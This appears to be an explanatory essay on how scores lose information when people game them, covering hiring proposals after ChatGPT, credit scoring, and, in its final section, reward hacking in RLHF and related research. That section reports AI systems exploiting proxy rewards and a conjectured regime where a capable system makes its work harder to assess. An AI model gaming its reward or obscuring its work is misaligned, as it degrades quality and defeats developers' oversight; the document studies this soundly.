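| Higher chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none |
| Share of variation in five-star results that the grade predicts | 1.3% | none |

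The proposals' grades were more spread out than before, but differences in grade no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Employers at least partly noticed this and gave the proposals less weight.

The last two rows of the table come closest to the standard of evidence, because they compare the score with an outcome across people. However, the grade predicted little to begin with, and only freelancers who were hired have an outcome. An employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal has probably seen some other strength, which makes proposals look less informative than they are. But employers relied on proposals more before ChatGPT, so this bias should have been larger then. It therefore can't easily explain why the relation between proposals and outcomes disappeared later.

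The comparison is also between two periods, and ChatGPT may have changed the jobs and the freelancers as well as the proposals. But if job outcomes had just become harder to predict, effort should have stopped predicting them too, and it still predicted them almost as well as before. The proposals, however, no longer reflected effort in the same way. Among those written with the AI tool that the website introduced in April 2023, the ones that took longer got lower grades.

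Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages would fall by 5%, saving employers roughly enough to make up for the weaker hires. These results depend on a measure of ability that the researchers inferred from freelancers' prices and effort.

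### Did AI even out gaming ability?

In the model, a tool that made everyone equally good at gaming should make a score more informative. AI did help weaker writers most. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's AI tool, which was open only to freelancers on certain membership plans. They compared freelancers with and without access, before and after the launch, and measured tailoring by how much a proposal's important words overlapped with the job post's. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. The gain from having access was less than half as large for freelancers who had been one standard deviation above average at tailoring as it was for average ones.

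Even so, proposals became less informative. On this website, AI evened out differences that had been useful to employers. A freelancer's proposal had worked like education in Spence's model, since better workers put more effort into tailoring it. If education took everyone half as much effort, Spence's employer could restore the old sorting by asking for twice as much of it. Employers can't restore it by asking for more tailoring when software writes a well-tailored proposal in seconds. Easier gaming reduced information here, as we'd expect from the result about stakes, but largely for a different reason.

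Evening out differences between applicants should help when those differences have nothing to do with the job. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and others with an older writing aid, which mainly corrected spelling and grammar. It helped workers get hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. Errors in English may be a poor guide to how well someone writes code, so employers probably lost little information when the aid removed those errors.

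AI also created a new difference between freelancers who used it and those who didn't. Of the freelancers who tried the website's tool, nearly half used it for fewer than a tenth of their applications, while about a quarter used it for more than nine-tenths. In Galdin and Silbert's data for 2024, proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 7.5 for all proposals. If about a fifth of proposals came from the tool, as their figures suggest, this gap accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in grades. That part of the loss does fit the model, because an employer can't tell whether the freelancer tailored a proposal carefully or used the tool.

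Employers adjusted within a month. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and getting an employer's reply weakened by 52% after the tool's launch. Tailoring had already explained only a tiny share of the variation in replies, and that share fell by 64%. Employers with hiring experience on the site discounted tailoring more than newcomers did. These figures measure how much employers relied on proposals, and only Galdin and Silbert's job ratings show whether they were right to rely on them less. The reward for tailoring also fell by 36% for freelancers who wrote their proposals without the tool, because employers couldn't be sure which proposals had used it.

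Experiments elsewhere find smaller effects in the same direction. Bo Cowgill and colleagues at Columbia Business School found that generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9% worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. This did not get those applicants more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

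On Freelancer.com, employers turned instead to reputation, a score the website calculates from past jobs and reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the link between this score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger after the AI tool arrived. They warn that this may favour established freelancers over newcomers, who have no record. Greater reliance on the score also increases the reward for buying a fake review.

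## What can the user of a score do?

Employers on Freelancer.com gave proposals less weight once AI tools had made them less informative. In the model, adjusting the weight to fit the latest data leads at best to the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik recommend giving the score less weight than the data justify, which reduces gaming and makes the score more informative.

### Giving the score less weight than it deserves

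The user's average squared error is the sum of information loss, which remains even in the best forecast, and misallocation loss, which comes from using any other forecast. Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m and both variances are 1 and the traits are uncorrelated, so k = 1. There, a user who ignores the score has a loss of 1.

| Weight on the score | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss | Weight that the resulting data justify |
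|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 (face value) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Misallocation loss is zero at the fixed point, its minimum, so a small change in the weight hardly raises it. Cutting the weight by 0.01 adds only 0.0004 to misallocation loss but lowers information loss by 0.0064, because people game the score less. Cutting it by 0.02 doubles the reduction in information loss and quadruples the added misallocation loss. Economists call this a first-order gain and a second-order loss. Further cuts keep lowering the total loss until the weight reaches 0.59, where another small cut would add as much misallocation loss as it removes in information loss.

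The best weight has a simple formula when the traits are uncorrelated. If η and γ are measured from their averages, the user estimates a person's natural score as β(η + mβγ) and misses by (1 − β)η − mβ²γ. As a share of the variance in natural scores, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + k²β⁴,

which is lowest where β + 2k²β³ = 1. The fixed point solves the same equation without the 2. A user at the fixed point takes the existing gaming as given and considers only how much of it a lower weight would let into her estimates. A user who commits in advance also considers that a lower weight means less gaming, and this second effect is as large as the first.

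By this formula, commitment reduces the squared error by at most about 9% from its level at the fixed point. The employer with four candidates and stakes of $40 would do best to commit to a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5. The gamers would then add about 8 points instead of 10, and her average squared error would fall from 12.5 to 11.5.

The gain can be much larger if weak candidates are the better gamers. With a correlation of −0.99 and k = 0.26, the only positive fixed point is a weight of 3.55. At that weight, weak candidates score almost as high as strong ones, and scores are only about a sixth as spread out as natural scores. The high weight encourages candidates to keep gaming, and the user's loss is 0.69. Committing to a weight of 1.59 would cut the loss to 0.01. A correlation this extreme is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that re-estimating a rule until it stops changing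 can produce a very bad rule.

### Why the lower weight is hard to keep

If a user commits to a weight of 0.59, her own data will then support a weight of 0.74. Her analysts can show that she is underrating high scorers and overrating low scorers. If she raises the weight in response, people will game the score more, and as she keeps re-estimating, the weight will move back towards 0.68. The people she scores must also believe that she will keep the weight at 0.59, because they decide how much to game by the weight they expect. In their slides, Frankel and Kartik note that a more complicated rule could usually do better than a straight line, but that a straight line is easier to verify and commit to.

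Competition makes commitment even harder. Suppose one small lender uses a weight of 0.59 while all its rivals use 0.68. Borrowers game the score according to what the whole market rewards, so the lender's restraint doesn't improve its data. It also attracts borrowers with low scores. If a borrower's score is 10 points below average, the rivals estimate her creditworthiness at 6.8 points below average and the cautious lender at only 5.9, so it offers her better terms than it should. Borrowers with high scores get better terms elsewhere. An agreement among all lenders to use 0.59 would reduce gaming, but each could then profit by secretly raising its weight to 0.74.

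Colleges that compete for students have the same problem, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions become less accurate as competition increases. They think government intervention or collusion might hold down the weight placed on scores. A dominant search engine has a better chance of doing this alone, because website owners respond to its formula in particular.

A user who can't commit may benefit from being slow to act. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who watches a startup's performance reports and can withdraw her money only when an opportunity arises. A startup with poor prospects can inflate its reports at a cost. Delays in acting can help the investor because they make inflating the reports less worthwhile. If she can act quickly, more precise reports may leave her worse off, because a bad startup that would otherwise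 soon be found out inflates them more aggressively.

### Relying on features that are hard to game

Most scores combine several features, some easier to game than others. A borrower can use a smaller share of her credit limit by spreading her spending over more cards, but she can't give herself a longer credit history. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) studies how an intermediary such as the credit-scoring company FICO should combine features when lenders see only the final score.

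Suppose that credit use would measure creditworthiness perfectly if nothing depended on it, but that borrowers can game it, with k = 1. Nobody can game the length of a credit history, but it measures creditworthiness with a random error as large as the spread in creditworthiness. A lender at the fixed point who sees only credit use has a loss of 0.32, as in the earlier table. Adding the length of the credit history lowers the loss to about 0.2.

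| Arrangement | Weight on credit use | Weight on credit history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Lender sees only the intermediary's score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Lender sees both features and can commit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a feature that nobody can game. The intermediary adds a little more by giving credit use less weight than the data justify, which discourages gaming. It also gives credit history more weight than the data justify, which keeps the score right on average. A lender who could see both features would want weights of 0.65 and 0.18 instead, but since he sees only their total, he does best to take the score as it stands. The intermediary therefore provides some of the commitment that the lender lacks. Ball finds that a feature's weight should be cut more if people differ more in their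 ability to distort it.

The arrangement fails if lenders can get the features themselves, for example by buying the full credit report. It also can't help when a score uses only one feature, and it requires an intermediary that wants lenders' decisions to be accurate. The designer must also find out how hard each feature is to game.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in advance

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how hard it is to manipulate different phone behaviours. They ran a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones. The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded their calls, texts, battery use and other behaviour. In some weeks, the researchers paid participants regardless of what they did, to record their normal behaviour. In other weeks, they rewarded a single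 behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (12 US cents) for each incoming call. They used the resulting changes in behaviour to work out how hard each one was to manipulate.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income or intelligence from phone use. The standard rule assumed that behaviour would stay the same, while the "strategy-robust" rule allowed for the gaming it would provoke. Participants could now earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed they had a high income. The researchers randomised which rule applied and whether participants could see it.

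Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, so the robust rule for income relied less on texts. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants don't see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants see the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3%. The percentages differ between drafts. They were 23% and about 8% in the 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and 17% and 6% in the 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*.

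The experiment also supports the idea that differences in gaming ability are what make a score less informative. The researchers estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, almost in proportion, as they should if each person's gaming is the product of the behaviour's manipulability and the person's gaming ability. When Björkegren and colleagues left hidden differences in gaming ability out of their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed nobody would game.

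The experiment offers encouraging but limited support for the remedy. The robust rule's advantage when disclosed is statistically significant across all characteristics together, but not for income alone. In their online appendix of August 2026, the researchers explain that they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed on them, so the average gain may be larger than it would be for randomly chosen characteristics. The model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, which implies that paying everyone the same amount would have missed the right payment for income by roughly $3.60, about as much as either disclosed rule did. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the experiment provides no evidence on repayment.

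Secrecy worked fairly well over these few weeks. Participants who didn't know the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But a secret rule can leak, or someone may work it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to learn how one lender approved loans. He took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Experiments like this are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, some of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules built on these guesses clearly beat the standard rule for one of the two characteristics tested and did slightly worse for the other.

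### Showing the score to fewer people

Limiting who sees the score can also reduce gaming. In the earlier example, landlords and employers started using a credit score, which raised its stakes fivefold, and the share of variation it predicted fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The landlords and employers gained 0.2, but the lenders who already used the score lost 0.3.

Sharing the score can still be worthwhile. If the new users only double the stakes, the share falls from 0.5 to 0.34, so the lenders lose 0.16 and the new users gain 0.34. The worst users to share with are those whose decisions matter a lot to the people scored but who gain little from judging them more accurately. A landlord choosing between two tenants who would both pay the rent may be an example, since getting the flat matters much more to the tenants than the choice does to him.

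Landlords have no reason to consider the lenders' loss when they decide whether to check scores, so without an outside limit the number of users can grow too large. But a rule that only stops landlords from asking may not be enough, because applicants with high scores could volunteer them, and landlords would then suspect everyone who didn't. Landlords who can't see the score must also rely on other evidence, which may be worse or just as easy to game.

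### Evening out gaming ability

In the linear model, halving the differences in gaming ability makes a score as informative as halving the stakes would, because both halve k. Frankel and Kartik prove that smaller differences also help a user who has already committed to the best weight. This supports offering free exam preparation, if it reaches students who would otherwise have none.

However, free preparation improves the score by increasing gaming. The table uses the same four candidates, again with stakes of $40 and the weight at its fixed point.

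| Who can game | Informativeness (R²) | Average points added | Average cost of gaming per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D only | 0.50 | 5 | $50 |
| A and C half as well as B and D | 0.68 | 10 | $140 |
| All four equally well | 1.00 | 20 | $400 |
| Nobody | 1.00 | 0 | $0 |

As A and C catch up, the employer can trust the score more and gives it more weight. Each point is then worth more to the candidates, so B and D also game more than before. When all four are equally good at gaming, each spends $400 worth of effort and they end up in the same order as if none of them had gamed. An exam that is hard to coach for would provide the same information without that effort. Free preparation is easier to justify if it teaches something useful, or if fairness to poorer students is itself a goal.

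It also removes only some of the differences. If students who already have tutors also attend the free course and gain just as much from it, the gap stays the same. A course is also unlikely to change how badly someone wants the place. In Kenya, people who reported advanced technical skills found gaming only about 9% easier than others did, and most of the variation in how easy people found it did not come from visible traits like this. A programme aimed at an obvious group, such as people with few technical skills, might therefore leave most of the differences in place.

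Some differences in gaming ability are also worth keeping, as employers on Freelancer.com found when AI evened out how well workers tailored their proposals. Before trying to remove a difference, the user of a score needs to know whether it is related to quality.

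## Does the result hold for an AI system trained on a proxy reward?

In Frankel and Kartik's model, many people with different gaming abilities face an observer who learns to discount their scores. When a developer trains an AI system, there is often only one system, and the reward function stays the same however much the system exploits it. For the result to carry over, the variation must come from something other than differences between people. The score may also lose information faster, because no observer discounts it and so reduces the incentive to game it.

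The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they prefer. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give responses that the reward model rates highly. The rating is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Other proxies include an AI judge's marks and the number of software tests that a program passes. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that don't serve the goal, for instance by padding answers because the reward model gives long ones higher ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to compressing many human wishes into a single number. Spence's employer had a similar problem when workers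 differed in two hidden traits and she saw only their education.

### What corresponds to the stakes?

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the system's starting behaviour. Training looks for the behaviour that maximises

average reward − λ·KL,

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the distance from the starting behaviour. To calculate KL, take each response the trained system gives, find how many times likelier it has become, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in units called nats, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

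A job candidate in the linear model also maximises a benefit minus a cost, and her cost is zero at her natural score. If the developer doubles the reward, training maximises twice the reward minus λ·KL, which is equivalent to maximising the original reward minus (λ/2)·KL. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty, just as doubling a candidate's stakes has the same effect as halving the effort she needs.

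*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) states that, under the best behaviour, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). If t = 1/λ, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to other responses by e^t, which is 2.7 at t = 1 and 7.4 at t = 2. t measures optimisation pressure and corresponds to the reward per point in the human model.

The equivalence is exact only if training runs until it reaches the best behaviour. Some training methods also cancel out the scale of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one that divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Without a penalty, the pressure depends mainly on how long training continues.

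### One system and four kinds of task

This illustration uses invented numbers and is not a published result. An assistant works on several kinds of task. On task i, the quality of its responses is normally distributed with mean η_i and variance σ_q². The reward equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance v_i. The system can exploit this error, such as the reward model's bias toward a confident tone.

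Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(t × reward), up to a constant. For normal distributions, this raises each average by t times its variance. The average score on task i becomes η_i + t(σ_q² + v_i), while average quality becomes η_i + tσ_q². The error variance v_i therefore corresponds to gaming ability, because the system can exploit errors more on tasks where they vary more.

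In the table, σ_q² is 1.

| Task | Starting quality η | Error variance v | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 1 | Score at t = 2 | Score at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| B | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Average score | | | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Average quality | | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R² across tasks | | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

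Suppose the developer wants to know where the assistant is still weak. At t = 1, she can't tell task B, where it is weak, from task C, where it is strong. At t = 2, B scores higher than C. In general, if v_i is unrelated to η_i and both have a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, R² is 1/(1 + t²). This is the formula for an employer who always takes scores at face value, with t in place of k. The information disappears faster than it would with an observer whose distrust reduces gaming, because the developer's scepticism about the scores doesn't change the reward.

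The assistant gets better at every task while its scores become less informative, so lost information and lost quality are separate harms. A developer who only wants a better assistant can accept these scores, but one who uses them to decide which tasks to trust the assistant with will make mistakes.

The loss of information depends on v_i differing between tasks. If v_i were 3 for every task, all scores would rise by the same amount and R² would stay at 1. In the example, training also shifts the averages but not the variances among responses to the same task, so the reward distinguishes good responses to that task from bad ones exactly as well as before.

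### When does quality itself fall?

For any distribution, not just the normal, a short calculation gives the rate at which average quality changes as t rises:

d(average quality)/dt = Cov(quality, reward),

where the covariance is among the responses that the system gives to a task at that level of t. In the example it is always σ_q², so quality climbs steadily. Quality starts to fall only when, among the system's current responses, higher reward goes with lower quality. So although a score can lose information across tasks while quality rises, quality on a task can't fall until the reward has become misleading about the responses to that task. A positive covariance before training is no guarantee that it will stay positive.

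*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured such a fall. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its ratings, the "gold" reward, as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on them. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

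The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone at 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data delayed or softened the fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

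Independent normal errors can't produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues point out that with such errors, optimisation would divide its gains between quality and error in proportion to their variances, so the gold reward would always rise with the proxy. They attribute the peak mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

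These curves show that quality falls and the gap between proxy and gold scores grows. They don't show how well the proxy reward distinguishes good responses from bad ones, or strong tasks from weak ones, because a gap between averages could come from an error that inflates every score equally.

### Extreme errors

Even a small amount of optimisation can go wrong if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger, from light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones.

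Suppose the reward's error is heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. Errors above a million are then extremely rare. If training makes the system produce such an error in one of every 100,000 responses, the average reward rises by at least 10. The KL divergence from the original system is only about 0.0003 nats, and average quality barely changes, because the other 99,999 responses are as before. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

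Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some behaviours get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting behaviour, yet are no better than it. A KL penalty can't rule these behaviours out, but a reward with an upper limit does. They don't prove that training will find them. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

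They also tested two open reward models, whose ratings of a language model's responses looked roughly normally distributed. A search for text with extreme ratings found little to exploit. Using the best such text in 1% of responses would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

If reward models have light tails, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that errors are related to quality, so that responses whose ratings are much too high also tend to be bad. Even a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality can fail. If it rates very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors about mediocre ones, the highest ratings all go to mediocre responses.

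Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for such relations between error and goal. They model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold.

| Form of Goodhart's law | Proxy's correlation with the goal, among outputs kept | Average goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Reaches its maximum |
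| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

In the benign form, the score becomes less informative but the outputs keep improving. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, even if they are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. At high thresholds, doubling the threshold roughly halves the correlation between score and goal among the selected outputs. The employer who hired only the top-scoring tenth likewise got better hires but a less informative score.

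Their example of the strong form combines a heavy-tailed error with a goal that tends to be low when the error is large. Heavier tails don't always do more damage in this example. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to about a quarter if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², but to about an eighth if it falls as 1/x³, which is a lighter tail. The relationship between error and goal can therefore matter as much as how large the errors get.

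### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, treat the loss of correlation as part of reward hacking. They argue that developers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour the developers have in mind. Their definition therefore requires a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward under some ordinary "base" behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base behaviour does.

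One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A system trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck. The researchers plotted proxy against true reward before and after training in five environments, and the correlation broke down in all of them. This is evidence that the proxy became less informative, as well as that the system's behaviour got worse, although the comparison is between situations one system gets into, not between different people or systems.

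Their remedy is a penalty for departing from the base behaviour. If r is the original correlation and both rewards are in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another distance measure that penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy reward by 1.5. If χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. Once χ² exceeds 6.25, the formula no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen at all. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

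The table gives the true reward in four of the environments. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Environment | Base behaviour | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, best penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
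| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The usual KL penalty prevented the collapse everywhere but brought no improvement in insulin dosing. In that task, the proxy counted the cost of insulin, so the system gave slightly less at each step. Each action stayed close to normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the situations the system reached worked better than penalties on its actions. These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, though, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that choosing that strength requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have in practice.

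### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang model how a system divides limited effort when the reward covers only some aspects of quality. They treat the system's behaviour as a compromise between the reward and the developer's real aims. Aspects that the reward leaves out get effort only because of the developer's aims, so the system neglects those aspects.

In the example of arithmetic and reasoning lessons, an even split of ten hours gave a total of 4.47. Suppose a system divides ten units of effort between two aspects of quality, with the same returns to effort, but the reward covers only one aspect and influences behaviour as much as the developer's aims do. The unrewarded aspect then counts half as much as the rewarded one, so the system puts two units into it and eight into the rewarded one. Total quality falls to 4.24.

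They also prove that the problem grows when a system uses many tools, if each pair of tools adds an aspect of quality, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. Ten tools then give 55 aspects, and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can run only two checks per tool covers 36% of the aspects with ten tools and 4% with 100. Counting aspects may exaggerate the danger, because most pairs may hardly matter.

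All this belongs to what Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime, in which the system games a fixed evaluation. The result concerns neglected quality. Because the model has one system and no hidden differences, it doesn't measure how well the reward distinguishes good work from bad. Wang and Huang also conjecture a Campbell regime, in which a system above some capability threshold spends effort on making its work harder to assess, so the evaluation covers less and less. That would be a direct loss of information, and more capability could leave the developer worse off. They have only a partial argument that the threshold exists.

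### Which measurements show lost information?

Recent experiments confirm that quality can fall while the proxy rises. Yang and colleagues trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap AI judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much marked a separate set of answers. On the medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap judge rose to 72%. On the science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

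This is strong evidence of lost quality, because a constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises. It is weaker evidence of lost information. Late in training on the medical questions, the cheap judge approved and the stronger judge rejected about 40% of all criteria, but this disagreement alone doesn't show whether the cheap judge could still rank the answers.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured information more directly. They trained small language models to summarise online posts, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard. As training moved the system further from its starting behaviour, they checked how often the proxy and gold models agreed about its current responses. Under ordinary training, agreement fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance. The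 proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked at a distance of about 100 nats from the starting behaviour and then collapsed.

The covariance rule leads us to expect this, since quality can't keep rising once the reward no longer favours better responses. Part of the fall in agreement may instead come from training making responses more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to rank. Ordinary training did produce uniform, template-like answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but similarity alone wouldn't make the gold reward collapse.

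Ono and colleagues compared responses from a single system. Their result therefore goes beyond the four-task example, in which the reward keeps its value within each task, but it doesn't test the example's prediction that scores become worse at separating strong tasks from weak ones. Testing that would require measuring the proxy and gold averages for many tasks at several levels of pressure, then comparing R² across those levels.

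It also matters which prompts researchers use to measure a reward model's accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted which reward model would train the best system much better than accuracy on a standard benchmark did. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) proposes checking the correlation between proxy and expert rewards before any training. In that work, a proxy that had learned only from numerical scores began to fail within 200 training steps every time. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that accuracy is not the only factor, because systems learn faster from rewards that vary more between their responses. A proxy can therefore even beat the true reward early in training, before reward hacking sets in.

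Other studies count how often systems exploit their rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two older models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, whose training relied much more on reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This fits the idea that more pressure produces more gaming, though the two models' training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general trend from such rates. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models exploited simple text-based environments without any training on them, and reinforcement learning did not correct this behavior. The frequency of hacking doesn't determine how much information the reward loses, because that depends on how unevenly the hacking is spread.

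### Limiting optimisation

Frankel and Kartik advise giving a score less weight than the data justify. This is awkward for an employer, because the same weight sets the candidates' incentive and determines her estimates. An AI developer can separate the two by training with a strong penalty and then interpreting the resulting scores as the evidence suggests. She also doesn't have to convince anyone that she will keep her word, because training responds to the penalty she actually applies.

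It is hard for her to know how strong the penalty should be. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the system had moved from its starting point, whether a penalty or the end of training had limited that movement. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, a very weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

The right limit depends on how good the reward model is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Moving K nats from the starting behaviour can raise true reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true reward. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normally distributed responses is about σ√(2·log n) above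 average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

A developer who lets K grow faster than log M risks optimising errors in the reward model, while letting it grow more slowly gives up real improvement. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it justifies twice the KL budget and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

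A developer can also reduce the weight selectively. Ono and colleagues estimated how small a change in the reward model would reverse its verdict on a response, and gave fragile verdicts less influence on training. With the smallest model, the gold model rated 60% of the trained system's summaries above a human-written one, compared with 21% after ordinary training and 16% before training. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the marking criteria at each step, so the system couldn't rely on any one of them. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell late in training, but to about 53% instead of 46%.

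Replacing the reward model during training most closely resembles the employer re-estimating her weight. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model on the system's latest responses before each round. Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the final gold reward by b·d·log k. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the first, which may not hold as the responses get harder to judge. Replacing the reward model also doesn't remove the independent noise in the error.

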